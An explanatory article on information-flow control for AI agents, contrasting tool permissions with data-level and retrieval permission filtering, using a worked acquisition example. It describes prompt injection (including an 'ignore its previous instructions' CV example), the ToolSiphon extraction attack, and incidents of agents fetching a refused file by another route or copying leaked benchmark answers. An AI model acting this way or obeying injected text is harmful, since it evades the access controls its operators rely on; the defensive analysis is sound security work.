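# Information-flow control for AI agents: do tool permissions limit what can be learned?

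## Agents, permissions and what it means to learn something

A language model is a program that continues whatever text it receives. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop where its output can trigger tools such as a mail search, a database query or a shell command. Most organisations limit an agent through tool permissions, which are rules about the tools it may use and sometimes about the arguments it may pass to them. Information-flow control, an older and stricter idea from computer security, governs where information may travel after a program has read it. Researchers have recently begun to adapt it to agents. A tool permission only keeps an agent away from a tool, but people easily confuse it with information-flow control because both look like ways of keeping an agent away from a secret. How far a tool permission also limits what anyone can learn depends on what else the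 agent may read and on who is doing the learning.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow much the same pattern:

1. The user makes a request. The program around the model puts it into a prompt, together with standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The model produces an output, which is either a reply to the user or a structured request for a tool call.
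3. If it is a tool call, the surrounding program runs the tool. The model itself runs nothing.
4. The program appends the tool's result to the prompt.
5. The model produces its next output from the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until an output contains no tool call. That last output goes to the user.

A model's context is the text it receives at a given step, and in Codex the context mostly grows. Each new prompt contains the whole previous one, so a document the agent opened on its third call is still there on its thirtieth, and when the user asks the next question. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of calls in a single turn. When the context gets too long, Codex replaces it with a compressed version, but the compression is meant to preserve what the model had taken in, so it isn't a reliable way to make the model forget.

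*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent loop formally, which makes it easier to see where a secret can enter. It treats the model as a function that takes a message history and a list of tools and returns either a tool call or a reply. A tool is a function that takes the stored data d and some arguments and returns a possibly altered store and a result, (d, arguments) → (d′, result). The planner sits between the model and the tools and chooses the agent's next step, which can be to query the model, call a tool or finish with a reply. In the simplest agents, the planner carries out whatever the model's last output requested.

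The store d is not among the model's inputs. The model has no contact with the mail server or the file system except through messages that the loop adds to its history, so anything it picks up about a secret during a run has to arrive in that text. (What it absorbed in training is a separate matter, and tool permissions do nothing about it.)

### Guards, lists and borrowed authority

Access control determines who may use which stored object, and its standard principles are half a century old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who admits visitors only if something they have matches something he knows. The guard often works from an access control list, which names the people and programs that may open the object.

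Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles come up constantly in writing about agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. They concluded from this second principle that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

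For agents, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, place the authorization check at each tool call. Giving the agent a broad credential at startup instead would mean checking once and trusting it from then on. They also explain that the check is harder here than in an ordinary application because the user who made the request, the model whose output selected the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be different parties. Authentication establishes which agent is calling, but a valid credential does not establish whether that agent is authorized to take a particular action for a particular person.

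Complete mediation ensures that every request to open an object passes through the guard, but it doesn't settle what an agent can find out. Saltzer and Schroeder concentrated on direct access and largely set aside what a user might learn indirectly, for instance by asking a database for the average of numbers that he may not read individually. They conceded that there seemed to be no conceptual reason for the distinction, and that the two cases required different mechanisms. For an agent, indirect access is the normal case, since so much of what reaches its context has already passed through a search engine, a database query or somebody's summary.

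A program can also pass every check and still do harm. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX and gave it permission to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

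According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own licence, and had no way to keep them separate. It could therefore overwrite the billing file on behalf of a user who had no right to do so. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and authorises its use. The compiler would then need a token from the user to write the debugging output, and a user without a token for the billing file could not direct the output there.

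Hardy's compiler wrote where it should not have, but the version of the problem that bears on learning involves reading. Suppose an assistant has a service account that can search all of a company's mail, and a junior employee asks it a question. If the search runs with the assistant's permissions instead of hers, she may learn the substance of messages she could never have opened, and the logs will show only permitted calls.

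A deputy that runs on a language model is easier to confuse. In prompt injection, text in the data that an agent reads acts on the model as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, in which a candidate hides a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The post calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because they have no internal division between instructions and data and only predict the next token. Programmers could repair a deputy like Hardy's, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully repair this one, and advises designers to put fixed safeguards outside the model. Costa and colleagues point out that much the same result can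 occur without an attacker, if a model misreads what the user wanted or makes a tool call that the task never required.

### Rules on tools and rules on data

A channel-level control is a rule about which tools or interfaces an agent may use, regardless of what data passes through them. Most permission settings are of this kind. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes rules that allow a tool, deny it, or make the program ask the user first. The program around the model enforces these rules, so no prompt can loosen them. Denying a tool by its bare name also removes it from the model's context.

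Its scope is narrower than it looks. The same documentation warns that a rule on the web-fetching tool does not by itself prevent network access, because an agent with command-line access can reach the same addresses that way. Codex has a similar gap. According to Bolin, its sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, and tools from other providers must enforce their own guardrails. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a University of Vermont help page for Claude Code users at the university, says the most common mistake is believing that the built-in sandbox restricts everything the agent reads.

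A data-level control attaches a rule to the data, and the rule is meant to apply whichever tool delivers them. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "putting strings on information". In their example, a client gives income figures to a tax adviser and wants to stop him from passing them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. Restricting who can access the figures doesn't prevent this, because the adviser is allowed to see them. In 1975 such systems were rare and their mechanisms incomplete. Modern versions for agents mark data with labels. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep working across many queries, describes the aim as keeping sensitive data from flowing to destinations without the authority to receive them.

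An access control list on a single document falls somewhere between the two. It can apply to every tool that opens the document, but it doesn't cover a sentence that someone has copied into an email.

Surapani and colleagues use one diagram to trace who passed authority to whom and another to trace where content came from and where it can go. They argue that a decision about a tool call needs both. They surveyed existing mechanisms through 89 primary sources and found the limits on aggregation especially weak, naming these as one of two principal gaps. Checking each call separately does little to control what an agent can learn by combining the results of many permitted calls.

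### Three possible learners

"Can the agent get at the secret?" runs together three questions, because there are three parties who might come to know something.

The first is the model. Its weights do not change during a run, so "learning" a secret has to mean that the text now in its context reduces uncertainty about the secret. That reduction is an upper limit on what the model can use, since a weak model may miss an inference that the text supports. For security, the upper limit is safer to use because the next model may make that inference.

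The user learns from the agent's replies, and may have fewer rights than the agent working for her. An outsider sees only the traces of the agent's actions, not its context or replies. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of observation traffic analysis, in which an intruder sees only the patterns in how people use information and infers some of its content from them. They counted it as unauthorised release when it succeeds. Costa and colleagues give a modern example, in which a search of the public web can have effects that others observe, even if only in a website's visitor statistics.

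A control may limit what the model, the user or an outsider can learn without limiting the other two. Taking a tool out of the agent's list limits the model, but a user with her own login can still open the same files by hand. A filter on the final reply hides a secret from the user, but the model has read it and may already have made tool calls that depended on it. Blocking messages to strangers limits what outsiders can learn, but not what the employee using the agent can learn. In a simple agent, where everything passes through the context, a model that has learned nothing about a secret cannot reveal it in a reply or a tool call. Keeping the secret from the user or an outsider does not ensure that the model hasn't learned it.

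The meaning of a security claim depends on whose learning it limits. Costa and colleagues assume that user messages are trusted and public, and that adversaries cannot see the exchanges with the model but can tamper with untrusted data and observe the effects of some tool calls. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also assumes that the user, the planner's model and the tools' code are trusted, and attributes the same assumption to earlier designs of this kind. A guarantee based on these assumptions mainly limits what outsiders can learn. A separate rule is needed to stop an employee from asking the agent for data she has no right to read and receiving it.

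### Measuring what someone has learned

Access is a yes-or-no affair, while learning comes in degrees. Information theory measures it as a fall in uncertainty. If a secret has several possible values and an observer gives them the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the observer's uncertainty in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

For n equally likely values, H reduces to log₂ n, so a fair coin carries one bit and a choice among four dates carries two. The amount the observer has learned is H before the observation minus H after it.

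An observer can gain information about a secret even if nobody states it and no possibility is ruled out. Suppose a manager will make an announcement on one of four equally likely dates, and a colleague notices a room booking that raises the probability of one date to a half and leaves a sixth for each of the others. The colleague's uncertainty falls from 2 bits to about 1.79, a gain of roughly a fifth of a bit, although all four dates are still possible. If the colleague would have seen the same booking whichever date the manager had picked, the probabilities would stay the same and the gain would be zero.

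A surprising observation can raise someone's uncertainty. A person who was 90 per cent sure of one of two answers and now thinks them equally likely has gone from about 0.47 bits of uncertainty to 1. Averaged over everything the observer might have seen, however, uncertainty never rises, and if all the values were equally likely at the start, no observation can raise it. Bits also don't measure how much the information matters. A share trader who has narrowed a takeover to two equally likely candidates is still one bit short of certainty but may already know enough to trade.

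### The acquisition example

A company is about to buy one of eight firms. To anyone outside the deal team, all eight look equally likely, so the target's identity carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. The papers that name the target are in a deal room, an online document store for the people working on the purchase. The company also runs an agent as an assistant. An administrator has denied the assistant the deal-room tool, and the program around the model always enforces that denial. The assistant is still allowed to search the company's mail, calendars and invoices, because staff use it for those searches.

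The model's context receives whatever the permitted searches return. An employee outside the deal team asks the assistant questions and reads its answers. The outsider, perhaps a supplier or a share trader, sees only what the assistant does outside the company, such as querying a public website or sending a meeting invitation. All three start at 3 bits. We must then work out separately for each how many of those bits are left after the assistant has done its ordinary work without access to the deal room.

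## What blocking a tool guarantees, and how the same data arrives by another path

Blocking a tool guarantees that the program around the model never executes a call to that tool, whatever the user asks or the model outputs, so no result from it enters the context. The model may get a refusal instead, which carries no information about the tool's contents if the wording is always the same. But if the system returns "not permitted" for files that exist and "not found" for files that don't, the refusal reveals which files exist.

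In the acquisition example, the guarantee is that the assistant will never receive a document from the deal-room tool. But the administrator wanted to protect the target's name, and the guarantee covers only that tool's output.

### When a block limits learning

Let S be the secret, K what the learner already knew, and O everything that the permitted tools return during a run. The learner's average gain is the mutual information between S and O, given K:

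I(S; O | K) = H(S | K) − H(S | K, O)

H(S | K) is the uncertainty before the run and H(S | K, O) the average uncertainty after it. The difference is zero in exactly one case, when O is independent of S given K, so that any set of outputs is just as likely under one value of the secret as under another:

P(O | S, K) = P(O | K)

The outputs have to pass this test together, because two results that reveal nothing separately may settle the matter in combination.

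O also depends on the agent, which picks its queries as it goes along. Call any rule for picking the next query from K and the results so far a policy. The agent follows one policy today, but a different question, a newer model or an injected instruction can give it another, and a guarantee has to cover them all. The quantity to bound is therefore the largest I(S; O | K) that any permitted policy can reach. (The queries themselves add nothing to it, since they depend only on K, earlier results and chance.)

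Blocking a tool removes the policies that use it, so the maximum can fall or stay the same. It falls to zero only if the outputs of the remaining tools are independent of the secret under every remaining policy. For example, if the deal team has so far written the target's name only in the deal room, and nothing in anyone's mail, calendar or invoices depends on which firm it is, then blocking the deal-room tool prevents the assistant from learning any of the 3 bits.

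The formula also works for the other two learners. For the employee, O is the replies she reads and K is what she knew beforehand. For the outsider, O is the actions he can see. By the data-processing inequality, a simple agent's replies and actions can carry no more information about the secret than its context does, unless the model's weights already contained the secret.

### One forwarded memo

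Suppose someone on the deal team emails a memo naming the target to the finance director, who has to arrange the money. The assistant is allowed to search the director's mailbox. When an employee asks it to list the large payments due next quarter, the search returns the memo, which puts the target's name in the model's context. The model's uncertainty about the target falls from 3 bits to 0. The deal-room tool stayed blocked, and an auditor who checks its log will find no successful calls.

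If the reply includes the firm's name, the employee gains the same 3 bits. She gains none if it includes only the fact that a large payment is due, because that would be true whichever firm was the target. The outsider gains none until the assistant does something visible that depends on the name, such as looking up the target's website.

An unreliable search doesn't make this much safer. Suppose the agent finds the memo in only a quarter of runs, for reasons unrelated to which firm it names. The average gain is then ¼ × 3 = 0.75 bits, but each run that finds the memo still reveals the full 3 bits, and the rest reveal nothing. A policy that searches the mail for the word "acquisition" may well raise the average back to 3 bits.

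Redacting the memo helps only to the extent that the remaining text gives no clues to the firm's identity. Suppose the finance director's copy has the name blacked out but still mentions the firm's home city. If the eight firms are based in four cities, two in each, the model gains 2 bits of information and has only two candidates left.

### Copies

Nobody in the memo example broke a rule. People forward documents, paste paragraphs into tickets and save attachments to shared folders, and a search index holds copies by design. Blocking access to the original location doesn't block access to any of these copies.

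Good measurements of this come from research on AI benchmarks, standard sets of test questions with known answers, which leak in much the same way. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that search the web while answering benchmark questions. Two of the three benchmarks it used, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, are behind an access gate on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models. Anyone who gets through the gate can upload an ungated copy, and some users had. Some had also removed the marker string that the benchmark's makers embedded so that developers could recognise the data and keep it out of training.

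Han and colleagues ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks and logged the sources each one retrieved. For roughly 3 per cent of the questions, the agents found a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face that included the answers. The rate was about 3.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, between 2 and 4 per cent on GPQA, and about 1 per cent on SimpleQA. In one logged case, the agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the one it had found, and chose the latter.

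Han and colleagues then blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 per cent, which is good evidence that the copies had been supplying answers and that the questions weren't simply easier than the rest. Across all of Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, the drop was modest, and far smaller than the drop from turning search off. For the strongest of the three agents, search roughly tripled the score on Humanity's Last Exam. Blocking Hugging Face had a modest effect partly because only a few per cent of the questions led there. But Han and colleagues also infer that a large share of the useful evidence, and so potentially of the leaked answers, was elsewhere, in papers, blogs and mirrors. Limiting the search to pages from before each benchmark's release lowered the scores on the same two benchmarks, which suggests that later pages were helping.

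The 3 per cent is probably an undercount, because the check covered only Hugging Face addresses containing telltale names. The experiment also doesn't separate leaked answers on other sites from legitimate reading. The rate depends on the search tool too. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using their own companies' search, almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. In the terms used above, they followed other policies over the same web. Their results are somewhat reassuring about those agents in mid-2025, but they don't show that the maximum over all policies is low.

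Han and colleagues conclude that filtering out a list of addresses is not enough and recommend several layers of checks. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) goes further and recommends testing agents in isolated sandboxes where they cannot retrieve benchmark material or answer keys. It also recommends private or freshly generated questions, which have no published copies to block.

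This also happens outside tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) describes a case found by the research lab Transluce. OpenAI agents were doing ordinary data retrieval when one server of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare refused them a public file, and they got the same file from another.

### Tools that contain other tools

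A tool B can contain a narrower tool A, meaning that for any result A could return, some call to B returns the same information. Blocking A while the agent keeps B does not change the maximum the agent can learn.

A command-line shell gives an agent access to a great deal of data, because it runs any program the agent writes and can return anything computed from the files its account may read. For example, command-line access gets around Claude Code's rule on web fetching. A browser in which the employee is already logged in gives the agent access to every web application she can open. A database tool that accepts any query can reproduce every fixed report built on the same tables. If the company keeps a synchronised folder of deal-room papers on a server where the assistant may run commands, the assistant can still read those papers after the company blocks the deal-room tool.

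What a general tool can access depends on the account and machine it runs on. A shell confined to an empty folder with no network connection can access very little. An administrator therefore can't determine what an agent can access from the list of permitted tools alone. She also needs to know what the process behind each general tool may read, and a different team usually has that information.

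### Other credentials and other agents

Two calls to the same service can return different data if they use different credentials (the passwords or tokens the service checks). Blocking one connection limits what an agent can learn only if the agent can't use another credential to access the same data store.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* relays an account by the security vendor NordLayer in which the official connection appeared to block an AI assistant from a company's Confluence documentation. An employee then asked about another route, and a different credential worked. NordLayer has an interest in such stories, and one case can't show how common they are. It is still useful because the employee, not the assistant, had the idea of trying another route, so training the model to respect refusals would not have been enough.

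What a credential can reach often depends only on the account behind it. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, used a language model to review the public documentation of 4,626 tools that supply agents with information. For 2,600 of them, or 56 per cent, it found no mention of any control finer than the credential itself, such as a restriction by document, row, user or role. They also had an AI coding tool inspect the code of 735 plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents, and it found no such control in 560. Zang and colleagues caution that a service may enforce limits that its documentation omits, and that a plugin without checks may connect to a backend that has them. Where no finer control exists, the agent can retrieve whatever its credential opens, which may be the entire source.

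An agent can also ask another agent to look something up. The second agent is then a tool for the first, and its answers count towards O. Suppose the legal department has an agent with access to the deal room, and the assistant may ask it which contracts need preparing. The answer could well include the target's name, even though each agent used only the tools on its own list. This is Hardy's confused deputy, with the legal agent in the compiler's role. To know what the assistant can reach, the administrator has to include the tools of every agent it may call, and of every agent those may call in turn. Alternatively, the legal agent can answer with only the rights of the employee who asked, but then her identity must be passed along with the request.

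### Memory and logs

Blocking a tool stops later reads but doesn't delete what the assistant has already read. If the administrator blocked the deal-room tool on Tuesday, whatever the assistant read on Monday may still be in a saved conversation, in the notes that some agents keep between sessions, or in a log that the assistant can search. The target's name can therefore be in the context on Wednesday even though the tool has returned nothing since the block.

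Such stores tend to hold more than their owners expect. Zang and colleagues cite an earlier attack, MEXTRA, which extracted the contents of agents' memories through conversation alone. The other NordLayer incident in TechRadar's article involved no attacker. A quality assurance engineer had a coding assistant review some software changes, and the project's instructions directed it to a configuration file for one access token. The file also held production passwords and credentials for other systems. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to an external AI service. It eventually flagged the exposure and recommended replacing the credentials.

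Replacing a leaked password is the right remedy because it makes every copy useless, but no comparable remedy exists for the leaked name of a takeover target.

Auditors need logs, but a log detailed enough to show what an agent has read is also a copy of what it read. Han and colleagues warn that sharing an agent's search logs can spread benchmark data beyond the original source. In the same paper, they also release the complete logs of their own experiments so that others can check the results. If an agent is allowed to search the system that stores its logs, blocking a tool won't remove its access to data it has already retrieved with that tool.

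### What the weights already hold

The data discussed so far reached the model during a run, but knowledge in the weights was there before the first query. In the formula, that knowledge belongs to K, so it lowers H(S | K) from the start. If the model learned the secret in training, I(S; O | K) = 0 because it has nothing left to learn. The permission settings then appear to work perfectly, even though the employee can still get the secret by asking the model.

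In their search experiments, Han and colleagues found that GPQA scores changed little when they switched search off or applied any of the other restrictions. GPQA consists of difficult science questions, and the agents could evidently answer most of those they got right without looking anything up. A model's weights are unlikely to contain a private decision made last month, though information in them about the industry may make some of the eight firms likelier than others.

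A developer can try to keep material out of a model's weights by removing it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for text on dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered versions. The stricter filter discarded any document containing two or more key terms from a list, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training phase and 9 per cent in a shorter final phase.

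The filter worked well on the path it blocked. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of test, which never shows the answer options side by side. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, far more than models that had seen the material and received safeguards afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Then they supplied the information by another path. They had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts, meant to be hard for a non-expert alone but trivial with the abstract. They tested the models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models performed well when given the abstracts, as did the unfiltered ones.

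A model that has no idea which of four options is right starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If the abstract settles the question, that model gains both bits, while a model that already knew the answer gains nothing. Filtering a subject out of the training data therefore makes the context matter more, and what the model can do with that subject then depends mostly on what its tools may fetch.

One defence, circuit breaking, did interfere with the use of the abstracts. It is a further round of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. Filtered models that had undergone it were less able to answer correctly even with the abstract in their context. The information was still available to them, so the upper limit on what they could learn was unchanged. When O'Brien and colleagues combined further training on the subject with access to the abstracts, every defence failed,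 which is a good reason to rely on the upper limit and not on a model's inability to reach it.

They also point out that a person who can connect a search tool to a model can usually run the search herself, so the model may add little. They see an advantage in the result for companies that keep their weights private. Such a company could leave sensitive material out of training and put it in a database open only to trusted users, since access checks can apply to database records but not to facts in the weights.

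### Filtering by record

Zang and colleagues tested how well such a check holds up against someone determined to get around it. Their attack, ToolSiphon, rebuilds the data behind one of an agent's tools by asking questions. The attacker is an ordinary user who sees only the agent's final replies. Each question is phrased to steer the agent towards the target tool, and it reuses names and values from earlier replies to reach records that haven't come up yet. With 200 questions against sources of 200 records, and no limits by user, ToolSiphon recovered 66 per cent of the records on average, or 74 per cent if the attacker had rough descriptions of the agent's other tools. Questions that weren't designed to extract records recovered fewer of them. On a medical source, 200 questions from a medical exam recovered 41 per cent of the records, and 1,000 recovered 53 per cent.

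For the access study, Zang and colleagues divided the records at random into three membership tiers, with 50 per cent in Normal, 30 per cent in Plus and 20 per cent in Pro. A Normal account could retrieve only Normal records, a Plus account could also retrieve Plus records, and a Pro account could retrieve everything. Before executing a request, the tool's backend verified the account's identity and filtered the records by its tier, so nothing the user typed or the model generated could widen the search. They then ran ToolSiphon from an account at each tier, again with 200 queries, against three kinds of source: a document store, a database and a search engine.

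| Records compared with the account's tier | Combinations tested | Average share of records recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Above the account's tier | 9 | 0 |
| Within the account's tier | 18 | 69% (range 51–86%) |

The nine forbidden combinations cover three sources and the three ways an account can reach above its tier (Normal to Plus, Normal to Pro, and Plus to Pro). The attack obtained no records from them, but it obtained about as much from the 18 permitted combinations as it had without any tiers.

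The zeros support filtering by record, and the independence condition explains them. A Normal account's results come from Normal records, so altering a Pro record does not affect them as long as the Normal records contain no trace of it. The filter therefore also protects against leaks by the model, because a Pro record never enters the context of a Normal user's session. Zang and colleagues also tried instructing the agent to refuse extraction attempts, but the better-informed version of ToolSiphon still recovered between 42 and 63 per cent of the records.

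However, the zeros are close to what the design guarantees. They show that this implementation of the filter was built correctly and that one attack, ToolSiphon, did not get past it, which is useful to know. Both of the study's recovery scores compare extracted text with whole records, so neither is meant to detect an attacker who has only become better at guessing what a Pro record contains.

The 69 per cent figure matters just as much to owners of valuable data. A filter by tier controls which records a person may see but doesn't limit how many she may collect. A clinic that pays for access to look up one guideline at a time can copy most of the collection through repeated lookups.

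The study didn't test what happens when records are copied elsewhere, such as when a Plus member pastes a Pro record into a shared note or a mail search turns up last month's export. Each record was in one store with one tier attached, and the agent's other tools drew on separate sources. In an ordinary company, many records would have such copies, and a Normal account could retrieve them even if the filter worked perfectly.

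## Permissions inside retrieval systems

A company's document search is messier than the stores where Zang and colleagues tested their record filter. Most agents that answer questions from company documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a document store and puts the passages it finds into the model's context before the model answers. To make documents searchable, the program copies them, splits them into passages and converts the passages into numbers, and it has to preserve the original document's access list through every step.

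Suppose the company in the acquisition example adds the deal room to its document search so that the deal team can query its papers through the assistant. The rest of the staff use the same search, so keeping the target's name secret now depends on the search returning deal-room passages only to the deal team.

### From document to answer

Take a twenty-page valuation of the target, which only five people may open.

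1. At ingestion, a connector signs in to the deal room and copies the valuation. Its account can usually read everything, so the copy succeeds whoever is on the access list. The connector has to collect the list too, and the list may name a group whose membership the company keeps in another system. A connector that collects only the text loses the list here.
2. A program splits the text into passages, perhaps 60 of them. Each passage needs its own copy of the access list.
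3. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a row of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. A vector has no place for permissions, so the list goes into separate fields beside it, called metadata.
4. The system adds the vectors to an index. A common type, HNSW, links each vector to some of its near neighbours, so that a search can hop towards the best matches without comparing them all. Deleting a passage may only mark its entry as deleted and leave the vector in place.
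5. When an employee asks a question, the system embeds the question and looks for the nearest vectors. Nearness measures relevance. Unless the system also checks the metadata, the valuation comes up for anyone whose question resembles it.
6. A ranking program reorders the results, often after merging them with those of a keyword search. If the keyword search ignores the metadata, forbidden passages come back in through the merge. A cache that stores results by question alone can also serve one employee's results to another.
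7. The system pastes the text of the top passages into the context and usually leaves their access lists behind.
8. The model writes an answer, which may mix several passages and has no access list of its own. If someone saves the answer in a shared folder, the connector will collect it again under the folder's list.

A list can also survive all eight steps and be out of date. Suppose the deal team removes an adviser on Monday. He loses access to the deal room at once, but the search keeps returning passages to him until the connector detects the change and updates the metadata on all 60 passages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls metadata filters brittle for this reason. A system can instead check permissions with the deal room or a central permission service for each question, which keeps the permissions current but makes every search depend on another service.

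Withdrawn content raises a similar problem. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) measures how often an agent's memory still returns a revoked policy. One defence it tests excludes records marked as revoked, which can only work if somebody has marked them.

### Before the search or after it

An employee outside the deal team asks which large payments are due next quarter. The system passes three passages to the model, and the store ranks its contents like this:

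| Rank | Passage | Similarity to the question | May she read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valuation of the target | 0.92 | No |
| 2 | Financing plan for the purchase | 0.90 | No |
| 3 | Calendar of supplier payments | 0.84 | Yes |
| 4 | Draft board minutes | 0.81 | No |
| 5 | Tax instalments | 0.77 | Yes |
| 6 | Office rent | 0.70 | Yes |

With no filter, the model receives the valuation, the financing plan and the payment calendar. If the system filters after the search, it retrieves the same three passages, drops the two she may not read, and gives the model only the payment calendar. If it filters before the search, it searches only the passages she may read, and the model receives the payment calendar, the tax instalments and the office rent.

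Filtering after the search can still keep forbidden text from the model if it happens before the system builds the context. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, the documentation of an open-source permission service, shows how to add document-level checks to a RAG pipeline with any vector database. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates filtering after the search as the weakest of three arrangements, because the store has already released the passage and only one filter keeps it from the model. It rates separate collections as the strongest, although they need more storage and a single search cannot cover them all. Its example, an insurer's claims system, combines all three: metadata filters, a second filter on the results, and a separate collection for the most restricted material.

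Filtering after the search can also leak information when the filter works perfectly. The employee received one passage instead of the usual three, so she can tell that something she may not read outranked the rest. Suppose she asks eight questions, each about financing the purchase of a different firm, and deal-room papers take all the top places only when she names the right one. Seven answers cite three sources and one cites none. She has then learned all 3 bits about the target, although neither she nor the model has read any of the deal-room papers.

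*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) studies attacks on databases that compute a query's result over all their data and then remove whatever the user may not see. The attacker chooses queries and tries to reconstruct hidden data from what is left. In the worked example, the system could hide the gap left by filtering if it kept searching until it had three permitted passages. But the extra searching might take measurably longer, and a keyword search may calculate its scores from word counts across the whole collection, including hidden documents.

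Namboothiri calls the stricter order authorization-first retrieval, in which permissions determine which passages the search may consider. If the permission lists are right, changing a forbidden passage does not affect the results, and a guarantee requires this independence. However, an HNSW search moves from one entry to its neighbours, so if the filter removes most of them, the search may never reach a relevant passage that the user is allowed to read. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) cites earlier work showing that filters break the assumptions these indexes rely on for accuracy. Some systems therefore let the search pass through forbidden entries without returning them, which leaves the results slightly dependent on what those entries are. A separate index for each group avoids this.

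### What the leakage rates count

In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 118 papers on defences for RAG systems and sorted them by what their experiments measured. From the 26 papers on access control, they conclude that late permission checks are far riskier than early ones. Much of their argument depends on two results from experiments that measured less than a quick reading suggests.

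Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Namboothiri for the claim that retrieving first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1 per cent of base queries. In their results table, they describe this figure as the rate at which the search retrieved unauthorised passages, so it measures what an intermediate component handled. The employee's question about payments would count as a leak under this definition, even though the model received only the payment calendar.

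The same table entry gives much lower figures, 41.3 and 29.5 per cent, for answers that contained restricted keywords, where the user apparently saw some of the restricted content. If all the percentages refer to the same set of queries, and the keywords came from the retrieved passages, then the model read forbidden text in at least three or four queries out of ten and at most in 86.1 per cent. A filter that worked before the context was built would have kept those keywords out of the answers, so some passages in the tested system must have got past the filter or reached the model before it ran. All the rates fell to zero when authorisation came first.

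Rates like these also depend on how many test questions target forbidden material. Another system in the survey started with unauthorised context in only 3.84 per cent of cases. *Securing the Agent* (2026) found that retrieval without permission checks leaked data between tenants (customers or departments that share one system) in 98 to 100 per cent of probes. Liu and colleagues, however, list its starting rate as 80 per cent. None of these rates predicts how often a given company's search would leak data.

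The other result comes from Budigi and Sirigiri's *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026). According to the survey, they used row-level security to cut leakage between tenants from 0.2 per cent to zero over 1,000 queries. With this database feature, an administrator attaches a rule to a table, such as "return a row only if the current user is on its list", and the database applies the rule to every query from an ordinary account. These queries return no forbidden rows even if the programmer forgets about permissions.

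Budigi and Sirigiri compared two designs on 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants. In the split design, a vector search ran on one table, a metadata lookup ran on another, and application code merged and filtered the results. In the unified design, a single database query did all of this. To measure leakage, they simulated the kinds of bug that occur in application filters. The leakage rate of 0.2 per cent, or two queries in 1,000, therefore depends on the bugs they simulated, and more bugs would have caused more leakage. They describe no language model in these tests, so the leaked documents appeared only in query results and reached neither a model nor a user.

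Finding no leaks in 1,000 queries is weak evidence on its own. A system that leaked in 0.3 per cent of queries would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing that result, so the count can't separate the two designs. The stronger argument is about how the unified design is built, but the paper claims more than it shows. Budigi and Sirigiri write that no application-level filter can be forgotten in this design. Yet the application has to supply the tenant and permitted users as conditions in the query they print, and another query could omit them. True row-level security closes that gap, though it still depends on the user being identified correctly. If the assistant uses one service account for all employees and passes on the wrong name, the database will enforce the wrong person's rights without reporting an error.

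Their design keeps the text, the vector and the list of permitted users in one database, so an update changes them together. The split design had a gap averaging 3.54 milliseconds between its two writes. Keeping everything together doesn't help if the authoritative list is in the deal room and the connector checks it only once an hour. Filtering early also didn't slow searches. The two designs were equally fast on plain similarity searches, and when searches had conditions on tenant and category, the unified design took 0.46 milliseconds and the split design 1.77. For collections of hundreds of millions of documents or more, they recommend keeping only the most active part in a unified database.

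### Following links

Some retrieval systems also store a graph, in which people, firms and documents are nodes and relations such as "mentions" or "signed" are links. The system starts with a vector search, then follows links from the passages it found to related material. This helps with questions whose answers are spread over several documents, but it means a forbidden document can enter the context through a link as well as through the search.

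In the acquisition example, the employee's search might find a law firm's invoice, which she is allowed to read. The invoice links to the law firm, which links to an engagement letter in the deal room that names the target. If the system checks permissions only in the vector search, the letter enters the context two hops later, even though she is not allowed to read it.

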